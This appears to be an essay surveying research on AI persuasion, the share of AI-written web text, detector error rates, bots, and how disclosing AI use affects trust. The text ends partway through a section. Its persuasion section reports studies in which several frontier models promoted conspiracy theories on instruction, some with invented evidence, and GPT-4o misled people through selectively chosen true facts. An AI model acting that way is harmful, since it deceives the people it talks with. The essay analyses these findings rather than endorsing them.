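In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with campaign advertising. In the first of their two experiments, with 12,988 participants, four chatbots raised support for giving in-state college tuition to immigrants without legal status by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement. But the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words per conversation, while the video lasted no more than a minute, so some of the difference may reflect how much material people received.

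These results show that AI can out-persuade people in written conversation, but they do not yet show that it is far more persuasive. A lead of four points over the best humans on a 100-point scale is modest, and *political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on two studies from 2025, describes AI as effective at persuasion but not extraordinarily so. People may also be less willing to have a long political conversation with a chatbot outside a paid study.

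### Persuasion and truth

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether persuasive AI is also accurate. Nineteen models argued with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, and the researchers rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The most persuasive instruction was to rely on facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when a model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For instance, when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

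The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply many facts runs out of true ones. Instructing a model to supply many facts does not always make it more persuasive, and Chen and colleagues found that it made GPT-4.1 less so.

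In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford sees it as good news that facts and evidence persuade people, since this suggests that they change their minds for sensible reasons. Whether it is good news depends on whether people can tell good evidence from bad during a conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI system that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

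When a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards argued for a conspiracy theory, participants' belief in it rose by an average of 13.6 points. When it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1 points. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant, and the standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger. Judging by these averages, someone who did not know the AI's instructions could have learned almost nothing about whether a theory was true from finding the AI persuasive. Large shifts in belief were more informative, because they were more than twice as likely when the AI argued against a theory, which was usually the correct side. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for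 one.

Developers and users can change these odds. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for a conspiracy raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against still lowered belief by 11. They also tested four of the most advanced models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to promote the theories, raising belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. The second premise of the argument from persuasive AI is therefore true of some systems and much less true of others, and a reader of an online argument seldom knows which system wrote it or what its instructions were.

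Checking individual facts is only a partial remedy, because GPT-4o could mislead people with mostly accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Readers can also be warier of anything that might come from AI, but general wariness would count against sound arguments too. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the arguments people use in public debate. Readers might then meet the same selection of true facts in many places and mistake it for the result of separate inquiries.

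### Whether people can still know things this way

Some philosophers fear a more general loss of knowledge. In one thought experiment, a driver in a county full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, happens to look at the one real barn. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that the driver knows this, because the driver could easily have looked at a fake. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* applies the same reasoning to online video. Someone who believes a genuine video could easily have believed a deepfake instead, so people may soon be unable to gain knowledge from videos they watch online.

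One reply is that people are unlikely to encounter a sophisticated deepfake. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that the philosopher Duncan Pritchard cannot use this reply. Pritchard holds that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. This is meant to explain why someone with one ticket in a huge lottery does not know, before the draw, that it will lose. The ticket is very unlikely to win, but it easily could, since only a few balls would have to fall differently. If a low probability of error were enough for knowledge, the ticket holder would know that the ticket will lose.

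Harris's advice about sources suggests a better reply. A viewer who believes any realistic clip could easily have believed a fake, but one who waits until a reliable broadcaster shows the flood would be fooled only if the broadcaster had made a mistake too. The number of fakes elsewhere online hardly matters to the second viewer. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* objects that people cannot be constantly alert to the kind of video they are watching. That is true, and someone scrolling late at night may lose knowledge that a more careful viewer would keep, but it does not follow that nobody can learn about a flood from a video.

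Arguments from unknown sources are also weaker grounds for belief than they were, but people can still learn from arguments if they have a reliable source for the facts. After the conversations promoting conspiracies, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, then had an AI correct the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracies fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction was also a persuasive conversation with a machine, and participants could check it no better than the first one. Their second change of mind was better founded because the researchers had designed that conversation to correct falsehoods and had told participants so.

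## How much online speech is generated or automated, and can anyone tell?

To know how much to discount flood reports, a reader needs some idea of how many are fake. Nobody has measured that directly, but researchers have estimated how much online text AI has written or edited. The share is large and growing, although it varies widely across the internet and depends on what researchers count.

### AI text on the web

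The broadest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

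Each page counts once in this figure, however few people read it. The researchers also sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, and 11.6% of its pages contained AI text. In the bottom tier, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% of pages did. The two lowest tiers account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021.

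PageRank also gives a rough idea of what people see, because it corresponds to the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. Over the whole period, that person would spend about 30% of their time on the top tier, which has only 4% of the pages. Weighting each tier's estimate by the time spent there suggests that AI text would appear on between 16% and 21% of the pages they visited, rather than 24%. Real readers also arrive through search engines and social media, so what they see could be quite different.

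### How detectors work and err

Visokay and colleagues had no record of who wrote the five million web pages, so they relied on two AI detectors. Open Pangram is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, which doesn't need such examples, measures how unlikely a text's words are under one language model, relative to how unlikely another model's predictions are under that same model. AI text tends to score lower.

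Both detectors make mistakes, and even a few false alarms can badly distort a low estimate. The table shows the results for 10,000 pages if a detector catches 75% of AI pages but also flags 2% of human ones.

| True share of AI pages | AI pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Total share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 198 | 2.7% |
| 25% | 1,875 | 150 | 20.3% |

When 1% of pages are AI-written, the detector flags nearly three times the true share, and people wrote most of the pages it flags. When 25% are AI-written, it flags too few, because the AI-written pages it misses outnumber the human-written pages it flags.

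Researchers who know both error rates can correct the distortion by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. For the first row, this gives (0.0273 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02), or 1%. Getting the error rates wrong matters much more when AI text is rare. If the researchers thought the false-positive rate was 1% instead of 2%, they would estimate 2.3% in the first row, more than double the true share. In the second row, they would estimate 26%, which is close to the true share.

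Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction:

1. They ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on every page with some English.
2. To measure false positives, they ran the detectors on pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, and treated every flag as a mistake.
3. To measure misses, they used AI texts of known origin, leaving out any collection that a detector had learned from.
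4. For each combination of language, page length, type of domain and PageRank tier, a statistical model estimated the share of AI pages that would best explain the flags, given the error rates.
5. They weighted these estimates by the number of pages of each kind in the archive.

The researchers set the detectors to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones, apparently because it reacted to website templates. As a check, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged only two.

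The 24% estimate may still be too low, because the two detectors tend to miss some of the same AI texts and the model does not account for this. Much of the AI text used to measure the miss rate also came from 2023 models, and detectors may miss more text from newer models. The estimates for other languages are especially uncertain, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of non-English AI texts in testing, and the test collection had none in French, Spanish or Japanese.

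A detector's result for a single text is harder to correct. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. The best detectors rarely make mistakes in tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors and found that Pangram's commercial detector had error rates close to zero. But Open Pangram's false alarms on old web pages show that a detector can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

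### Articles, posts and searches

Other studies cover narrower parts of the internet. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, examines English-language pages. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated With Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) covers LinkedIn, and *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) covers 51 Reddit communities. Visokay and colleagues summarise an audit of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues. The marketing agency Graphite tracked newly published articles, and the claim-checking site Lenz cites its results.

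| What the researchers counted | Period | Share with AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-only web pages | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language web pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English-language pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
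| New online articles | Early 2025 to early 2026 | About half | Graphite, cited by Lenz |
| Articles in 1,500 American newspapers | Summer 2025 | About 9% | Russell and colleagues, summarised by Visokay and colleagues |
| LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words | June 2025 to February 2026 | 23% | Wu and colleagues |
| Long comments in Reddit's r/politics | 2022 to 2024 | At most 1.3% in any month | La Cava and colleagues |

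The estimates of 33% and 10% for English pages are surprisingly far apart, since both teams ran Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for the detector's errors, but that does not seem to explain the whole gap. Even if the detector missed half of all AI pages, the true share in their sample would be only about 18%. Visokay and colleagues also extracted each page's main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, whereas Pew Research Center's methodology describes using the whole body text, which may include menus and other standard wording. It is unclear how much this difference matters, so the share for English pages remains quite uncertain. Both teams found that AI text had risen steeply and was much more common on .com sites than on university and government sites.

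New material contains more AI text than the web as a whole because many older pages predate ChatGPT. Pew's figure for newer pages is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date. Graphite found that the share of new articles written mainly with AI had hardly changed since early 2025. The share of all pages with AI text can still rise as these articles accumulate, but that alone would not explain why growth has nearly doubled. AI text may now be spreading faster on other kinds of pages, such as small business sites.

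The results also depend on how much AI text a document must contain to count as AI-written. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) reports in *How do we know if writing is AI?* that almost half of the economics papers on the preprint server arXiv contain at least one 300-word passage that a detector classifies as AI. Such a paper may be almost entirely human-written.

The figures for social media are less certain. On LinkedIn, the detector also flagged 6.6% of posts written before ChatGPT's release. Correcting for these false alarms puts the AI share at about 18% if the detector caught every AI post, and higher if it missed some. Pangram, which sells detectors, has put the share above 40% for long posts. LinkedIn may also be a poor guide to political debate. Wu and colleagues found that politics was the main topic of 1.6% of posts by the heaviest AI users, compared with 5.9% for the lightest.

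La Cava and colleagues were deliberately cautious in their Reddit figures. They counted a comment as AI-generated only if the detector was at least 99% confident, and they excluded the three-quarters of comments that were shorter than 250 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The highest monthly share in any community was 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers in February 2023. The data end in 2024, so AI text could be much more common on Reddit now.

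None of these studies measures what people read. Pew Research Center has some evidence about search engines, which now often show an AI-written summary above the results. Its *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) found that about six in ten of the 900 American adults it studied visited a search page with such a summary in March 2025. In a February 2026 survey, reported in Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% of American adults said they read them. These figures count anyone who saw or read any AI summaries, so they do not show how much of a typical person's reading is AI-written. But they suggest that AI text reaches many people who never visit an obscure website.

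### Automated accounts

Whether AI wrote a post is a separate question from whether a bot posted it. A person can paste a chatbot's answer into a reply, and a simple bot can repost what people have written. If a supporter posts a campaign's AI-written message under her own name, the post counts as AI text, but her account is not a bot.

Bots are harder to count than AI-generated web pages. Platforms can examine login records and devices, but outside researchers can usually see only an account's public activity. Researchers can use pre-2022 web pages as a sample of human writing, but they have no comparable sample of purely human accounts, because social bots existed long before ChatGPT. Even the definition of a bot is uncertain, because some accounts are run jointly by a person and a program.

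Many researchers have used Botometer, a tool that uses an account's activity to estimate how likely it is to be automated. In SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello calls this approach extremely problematic, citing three papers on the tool's false positives and validity. False positives distort bot counts as well as estimates of AI text. Suppose 5% of accounts are bots, and a tool catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of human accounts. It would flag 13.5% of all accounts, and about 70% of those would belong to people.

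Platforms' estimates draw on better data, but outsiders cannot easily check them. In 2022 Twitter, now X, told US regulators that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts, based on a staff review of sampled accounts. That estimate predates both ChatGPT and the company's change of ownership, so it is a poor guide to X today. False or spam accounts are also not the same as bots, since a person can run a fake account by hand and a labelled bot is not fake.

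Even an accurate count of bot accounts would not show how much bots post. If 5% of accounts are bots and each posts ten times as often as a person, bots produce about a third of all posts. Claims that bots make up half or more of the internet usually concern web traffic, which includes visits by search engine programs that index many sites without posting anything.

### Whether people can recognise AI text

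Readers can barely tell from a single post whether AI wrote it. SMC España describes a study in *PNAS* in which 1,122 people tried to distinguish real social media posts about a 2024 US presidential debate from AI-generated ones. They correctly identified the AI posts in 58.6% of comparisons, slightly better than guessing. If each comparison contained one post of each kind, readers were only about 1.4 times as likely to judge a post AI-written when it was as when it wasn't (a likelihood ratio of 1.4).

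Gayo Avello objects that the researchers assumed the real posts were human-written, though some may have come from bots or people using AI. Such posts would make readers look worse at the task than they are, but probably not by much. If AI had written a tenth of the supposedly human posts, readers' accuracy on the remaining pairs would still be only about 60%.

People misjudge what is AI-generated partly because they rely on misleading clues. Participants in the *PNAS* study tended to think that negative posts came from people and positive ones from AI. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a Turing test in Finnish, in which judges tried to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The judges often went wrong by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated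 language are flawed*, showed that AI systems could exploit such clues to produce text that people judged more human than real human writing.

Clues that text is AI-generated can also become less useful as people start to write and talk like chatbots. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted podcast conversations after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants picked up some of a chatbot's words after a brief chat with it.

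Software does considerably better. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine AI models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell these from human replies. The classifier was at least 85% accurate when the models worked from a description of the user. When the researchers also gave the models examples of the user's writing and picked the most human-looking of 20 attempts, it was still right 70% to 80% of the time. Emotional tone was one of the most persistent differences. Four of the five researchers published a 2026 *PNAS* paper whose title includes the claim that AI-generated language "remains systematically distinguishable from human communication".

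This is compatible with people's poor performance. The classifier was trained on many labelled replies from the same models and platforms, and could combine small differences that a reader would never notice. Readers of a real feed get no such training and rarely learn whether their guesses were right. The classifier's task was also easier than finding AI posts on a real platform, because half the replies in its test were AI-written. If only 5% were, a classifier with 80% accuracy on both human and AI replies would be wrong about more than four-fifths of the replies it flagged as AI-written. The models Pagan and colleagues tested were also mostly small and far weaker than the best models of 2026, although the one large model was not noticeably more human-like.

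Small differences also become clearer across many texts. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of human posts and 15% of AI posts. Finding it in one post reveals little about whether a human or an AI wrote it. But a thousand human posts would contain it about 100 times and a thousand AI posts about 150 times, a gap unlikely to be chance. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) similarly combines a detector's results across users, times and topics to look for AI-written campaigns.

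Short posts are hardest to identify for the same reason. If each sentence of an AI text is 1.5 times as likely to come from AI as from a person, one sentence raises a reader's confidence from 50% to only 60%. Ten such sentences would raise it to 98% if they were independent evidence, but sentences in the same post usually share a style, so each adds less. Both the readers in the *PNAS* study and the classifier were worst at spotting AI text on X, where posts are often short. Some detectors work better on short text than others, and Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's largely kept its accuracy on passages under 50 words.

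Because of this difficulty, studies often leave out short posts. Wu and colleagues excluded the 29% of their collected LinkedIn posts that were under 50 words. Most of the 2,000 replies under the flood post would be too short for any of these studies, so the estimates are of very little use for judging how many such replies AI writes.

### Prevalence and evidential value

The share of text written by AI differs from the share of fabricated sources in the earlier flood calculations, because AI text can depend on the facts as closely as human text does. The AI share includes a resident's accurate list of closed roads if AI wrote it up, but leaves out a false rumour that somebody typed by hand. Detectors measure how a text is written, not whether it is accurate, and a rise in AI text makes online speech less reliable only if the new text is less accurate than what readers would otherwise have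 seen.

The effect of AI-written text on what people believe also depends on how many people read it. One false summary at the top of a popular search could send many drivers down a flooded road, and so do more harm than a thousand AI-written pages about the river that nobody opens.

By the broadest estimate, about three-quarters of web pages contain no AI text. The "dead internet" theory, which holds that bots and generated content have largely replaced human activity online, is therefore not true of the web as a whole, though it is closer to the truth for newly published articles.

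## What does a message show when its author wrote it with AI?

When AI helps to write a message, what readers lose depends on what the AI did and what the readers want to infer. A driver choosing a route needs to know whether a list of closed roads is accurate, while a neighbour deciding whom to thank wants to know whether the list's author put any effort into it.

### Degrees of help

The table covers five kinds of AI help and four things a reader might infer. It assumes that the author is honest and, except in the last row, reads the result before posting it.

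| What the AI did | What the author believes | What the author knows | How much effort they made | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling | Same evidence as before | Same evidence as before | Slightly weaker evidence | Slightly weaker, as familiar mistakes disappear |
| Translated the message | Good evidence, apart from nuances the author can't check | Good evidence about the facts, none about the language | Good evidence if the content took work | Weak, as the phrasing is the software's |
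| Reworded a draft | Good evidence of the main claims, weaker for tone and certainty | Good evidence if the facts were in the draft | Weak, as polish costs nothing | Weak |
| Wrote the text from a short prompt | Shows what the author accepts, but perhaps not what they would have thought of | Weak, as the facts may come from the AI | Weak | Very weak |
| Wrote a text the author never read | Shows little beyond the prompt | Shows little beyond the prompt | Almost none | Only whose account it is |

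Translation software can introduce errors that the author can't detect. If a resident writes that the water may reach the school and the software turns "may" into "will", neighbours will overestimate how sure the resident is. But a text drafted entirely by AI can still be good evidence of what the sender believes. Similarly, a signature on a petition shows that the signer agrees with it, provided they read it, even though someone else wrote it.

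*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) divides AI help with social media posts into four stages: only brainstorming, changing the form of a draft, adding content, and writing nearly everything. For a reader who wants facts, the biggest change comes when the AI starts adding content, but readers don't seem to notice. In the experiment, participants rated posts 0.23 points more trustworthy on a five-point scale when a model had added an idea of its own than when it had only refined the text. If a model adds a plausible fifth road to a resident's list of four flooded roads, readers will probably believe it as readily as the others, though nobody has seen water there.

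Readers can't tell from the name above a post which kind of help the author had. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors.

### Sounding like the author

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can recognise a public figure's real words by how they sound. Their paper, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, used 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which panellists answer the audience's questions. Half the panellists were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors. For each answer, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a competing one, using only the question and the opening paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article.

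The researchers showed these answers to 948 British adults without mentioning AI. Participants rated the AI answers as more authentic than the real ones, meaning more likely to have come from the named speaker, and as more relevant and coherent. The gap in authenticity was smaller when people saw both answers side by side, but it remained.

Participants rated real answers as less authentic when the researchers attributed them to the wrong panellist. They could therefore judge whether an answer suited a speaker, but that does not prove the speaker gave it. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the 255 pairs that participants had judged different in content, and in 13 of them the AI took a different position from the real panellist. This suggests that about 13% of all the AI answers misrepresented the speaker's position.

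The comparison favoured the AI in one respect, since the panellists spoke live and the AI composed text. In 14 of the 50 pairs, only the AI answered the question. A politician's carefully written statement would be harder to beat. Even so, an answer that sounds like a politician is poor evidence that the politician gave it, and readers do better to check whether it appeared on the programme or on the politician's own account.

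### Opinions that come from the assistant

A writing assistant can also change what its user believes. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people in total wrote about social issues. Some of them had an assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, these people's opinions had moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them had not noticed that it was biased.

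Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and that a shift occurred even when people rejected the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning participants about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. Perhaps people find a view more convincing when they have partly written the case for it.

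A post written this way can be sincere, and readers would be right to infer that its author holds the opinion. But the opinion is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because it partly reflects how someone set up the software. If a thousand residents use the same assistant to write about a proposed flood barrier, and it shifts their opinions in the same direction, their errors will not cancel out. The researchers biased their assistant on purpose, however, so ordinary assistants may shift opinion much less. Assistants biased in different directions could also partly offset one another.

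Shared assistants may also make different people's writing more alike. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sourati and others as finding that AI-generated text is less diverse. This concerns variety between texts, which can fall even if each text has a rich vocabulary. In the *Question Time* study, the AI answers used more varied words than the real ones, and Joos and colleagues found that AI editing hardly changed the variety of words within a post. If many authors use the same vocabulary, similar wording becomes weaker evidence that they copied one another or worked together. For example, two residents who have never met could post nearly identical paragraphs about the barrier because they asked the same model for help.

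### Whether AI help lowers trust

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, argue that AI help threatens trust on social media. They claim that people tend to trust messages less when AI is involved, and that this lower trust is justified for some messages but not others. Because readers have difficulty telling which, those who trust as much as before risk being gullible, and those who trust all such messages less will treat some honest authors unjustly.

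An experiment by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, supports the descriptive claim. They showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, sent by someone called JT, and then told them who had written it. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

| | JT wrote it alone | JT had AI help | AI wrote it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
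| Social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |

The low ratings in the last column are at least partly reasonable. The researchers had told these participants that JT gave the AI no help or oversight, so they had good reason to doubt that the message expressed JT's views. The assisted post's drop from 5.59 to 4.80 is harder to justify, since participants had learned that the AI only helped JT refine and present JT's own thoughts. The same help made no significant difference to the email's ratings.

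Readers may assume that AI did everything when a label doesn't say how much it did. Sahebi and colleagues describe an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing. This happened even when the headlines were true and a person had written them, because participants assumed that AI had produced them without any human oversight. But in a larger experiment by Li and Yang, cited by Joos and colleagues, an AI label did not significantly change how accurate or credible people found the content.

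An AI label can also reduce how much readers learn from a message. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 participants. Those who learned at the start that AI had generated a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information.

Readers may trust AI-written messages no less than others when the messages aren't labeled. Joos and colleagues asked 214 LinkedIn users to rate real posts from before 2020 and versions that AI had altered. Average trust ratings for the two differed by less than 0.02 points on a five-point scale. When participants then tried to say which posts AI had altered, they identified 43% of the altered posts but also suspected 22% of the untouched ones. A participant's suspicion was therefore weak evidence that AI had altered a post, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.

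Readers can trust a message less because they suspect AI wrote it, even when they are wrong. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) calls this the Replicant Effect. Joos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Participants who believed that the set mixed human and AI profiles placed less trust in the ones they suspected AI had written. The effect did not appear when participants believed that AI had written every profile.

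The penalty was also very small when people had money at stake. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, by Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), one player wrote to a stranger, who then decided how many points to send the writer. The points tripled on the way, and the writer chose how many to return. Across two studies with 1,637 participants, writers who used AI earned about as much trust as those who wrote alone, whether or not the stranger knew they had used it. In the larger comparison, messages written without AI received slightly more points. AI users wrote faster, so in that study they earned more trust per minute of writing.

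A single exchange between strangers over money is very different from a condolence message. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* reports that users of AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. The descriptive claim holds mainly for messages that readers know or suspect involved AI, and more for personal messages than practical ones.

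### Whether readers should trust such messages less

Sahebi and Formosa are right that lower trust is sometimes justified. A tailored cover letter on Freelancer.com stopped predicting good work once software could write it, and a post that its author never read is poor evidence of what the author thinks. In other cases, lower trust is a mistake. A resident who needs a translator to describe a flood knows as much about it as a neighbour who doesn't.

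The case for AI help goes further than these exceptions, because people who struggle with a language, or with writing in general, may already be giving readers a false impression that AI can correct. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people replied to others seeking emotional support. Those who received AI suggestions expressed more empathy, especially if they had found it hard at first.

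Whether this makes a warm reply better evidence of concern depends on who else uses the suggestions. Suppose that, without AI, 50% of people who care write a warm reply, as do 10% of those who don't. People who care are then five times as likely to write one, but half of them seem cold. If AI raises the figures to 95% and 60%, people who care are only about 1.6 times as likely to write a warm reply, so readers learn less from it, but only 5% of people who care seem cold.

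AI may also bring in people who would otherwise have stayed silent. *Behind the Counter* (2024) found that people who write counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful posts) were drawn to AI by its practical advantages, though most doubted that it could convey their emotions or get its facts right. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores among authors in Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain. Nearly all the posts from these countries were in English, so the differences may reflect people using AI to write in a second language, but they are small and could have other causes.

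If AI is especially helpful to people who find writing difficult, a general penalty on AI-written messages affects them more than others. Sahebi and colleagues give the example of non-native speakers. They also warn that people could exploit the penalty by claiming without evidence that an opponent's message is AI-written, so that others will ignore it.

Sahebi and Formosa's argument is weakest where it makes readers choose between normal trust and generally reduced trust, because readers can trust a message for one purpose and not for another. Persuasion's *You Can't Trust Anything Anyone Writes* argues that authentic expression helps people understand what is true. AI does make it harder to tell whether a writer means what they say, but readers can believe a list of closed roads if its author has been right before, without concluding that the author cares. They can also ask which roads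 the author walked down.

Even careful readers still face part of the dilemma. In the earlier flood example, when a quarter of the sources were fabricated, a reader who couldn't tell which ones should have been only 68% confident after a report, although 80% confidence was justified if the source was honest. Readers who can't tell which AI-assisted authors have checked the river are in the same position, so they give honest authors less credit than they deserve. It seems wrong to call these readers unjust for using the best available estimate. The charge is much stronger against a reader whose confidence drops to 55% because the writing sounds like a chatbot.

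### Why authors hide AI use

People say they want authors to disclose AI use, but authors have good reason not to. In Sahebi and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the importance of disclosure at 5.4 out of 7. They also predicted that disclosure would hardly affect their opinion of a text, but the ratings of JT's post suggest that it does. Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox.

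Disclosing AI use also seems to reduce engagement on TikTok. Carney, Riveros and Tully analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that posts with an AI disclosure received about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one.

An author who doesn't disclose AI use avoids this penalty and will often escape suspicion. Asking the AI to hide its involvement may not help. When Joos and colleagues told models to make a post sound less like AI, readers identified AI use in 45% of the results, compared with 39% when the models were told only to refine the post. Organisations that expect to be found out have more reason to disclose. Long and colleagues found that disclosing AI use at the start preserved the credibility of the institution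 behind a health message.

If few authors disclose that they used AI, readers learn little from a missing label. Suppose AI helped with 40 of 100 posts and 10 of those 40 are labelled. Of the 90 unlabelled posts, 30 still involved AI, so a missing label lowers the probability of AI help only from 40% to 33%. Readers who penalise every labelled post make this worse by discouraging authors who would otherwise disclose. A legal duty to label would help only if someone could detect the authors who ignored it.

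### What likes show about AI-assisted posts

The LinkedIn study by Wu and colleagues suggests that AI help might even bring an author more attention. They used a detector to give each of 995,629 posts an AI score from 0 to 1, then compared posts by the same author. Only authors with at least two posts could be included, which left 559,149 posts. A score 0.1 higher went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. The median post in the full collection had 76, so that is about one more.

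A few features of the posts account for most of the association between AI writing and overall engagement. Length accounts for about 60% of it, because posts with higher AI scores were longer and longer posts got more engagement. Having fewer links accounts for another 34%, and asking readers to comment, share or follow accounts for most of the remaining 5% or so. Once the researchers controlled for these and several other features, almost no association remained.

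The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 received 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting history, and those whose scores fell by at least 0.1 received 6.4% less. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Authors may use AI when they especially want a post to do well, such as when announcing a new job, and colleagues might congratulate them however they wrote it. When the researchers compared posts by different authors, each 0.1 increase in AI score went with slightly fewer reactions but about 10% more comments.

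These results give readers little reason to discount likes just because AI helped write a post, and more reason to doubt what likes measured in the first place. Posts with a link got 17% less engagement than the same author's posts without one, even though a reader may need the link to check a claim. Posts that asked for comments got about 60% more of them, and some of these posts told readers to comment with a particular word to receive advice. Such comments show that people wanted the advice but don't show whether they believed the post.

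## Can coordinated accounts manufacture the appearance of agreement?

People who comment on a post to receive advice inflate its numbers without meaning to mislead anyone. People who run coordinated accounts often do so to make a view look more widely held than it is. They use many methods, and AI has made most of them cheaper. It is much less clear whether these methods change many people's minds.

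### How fake likes attract real ones

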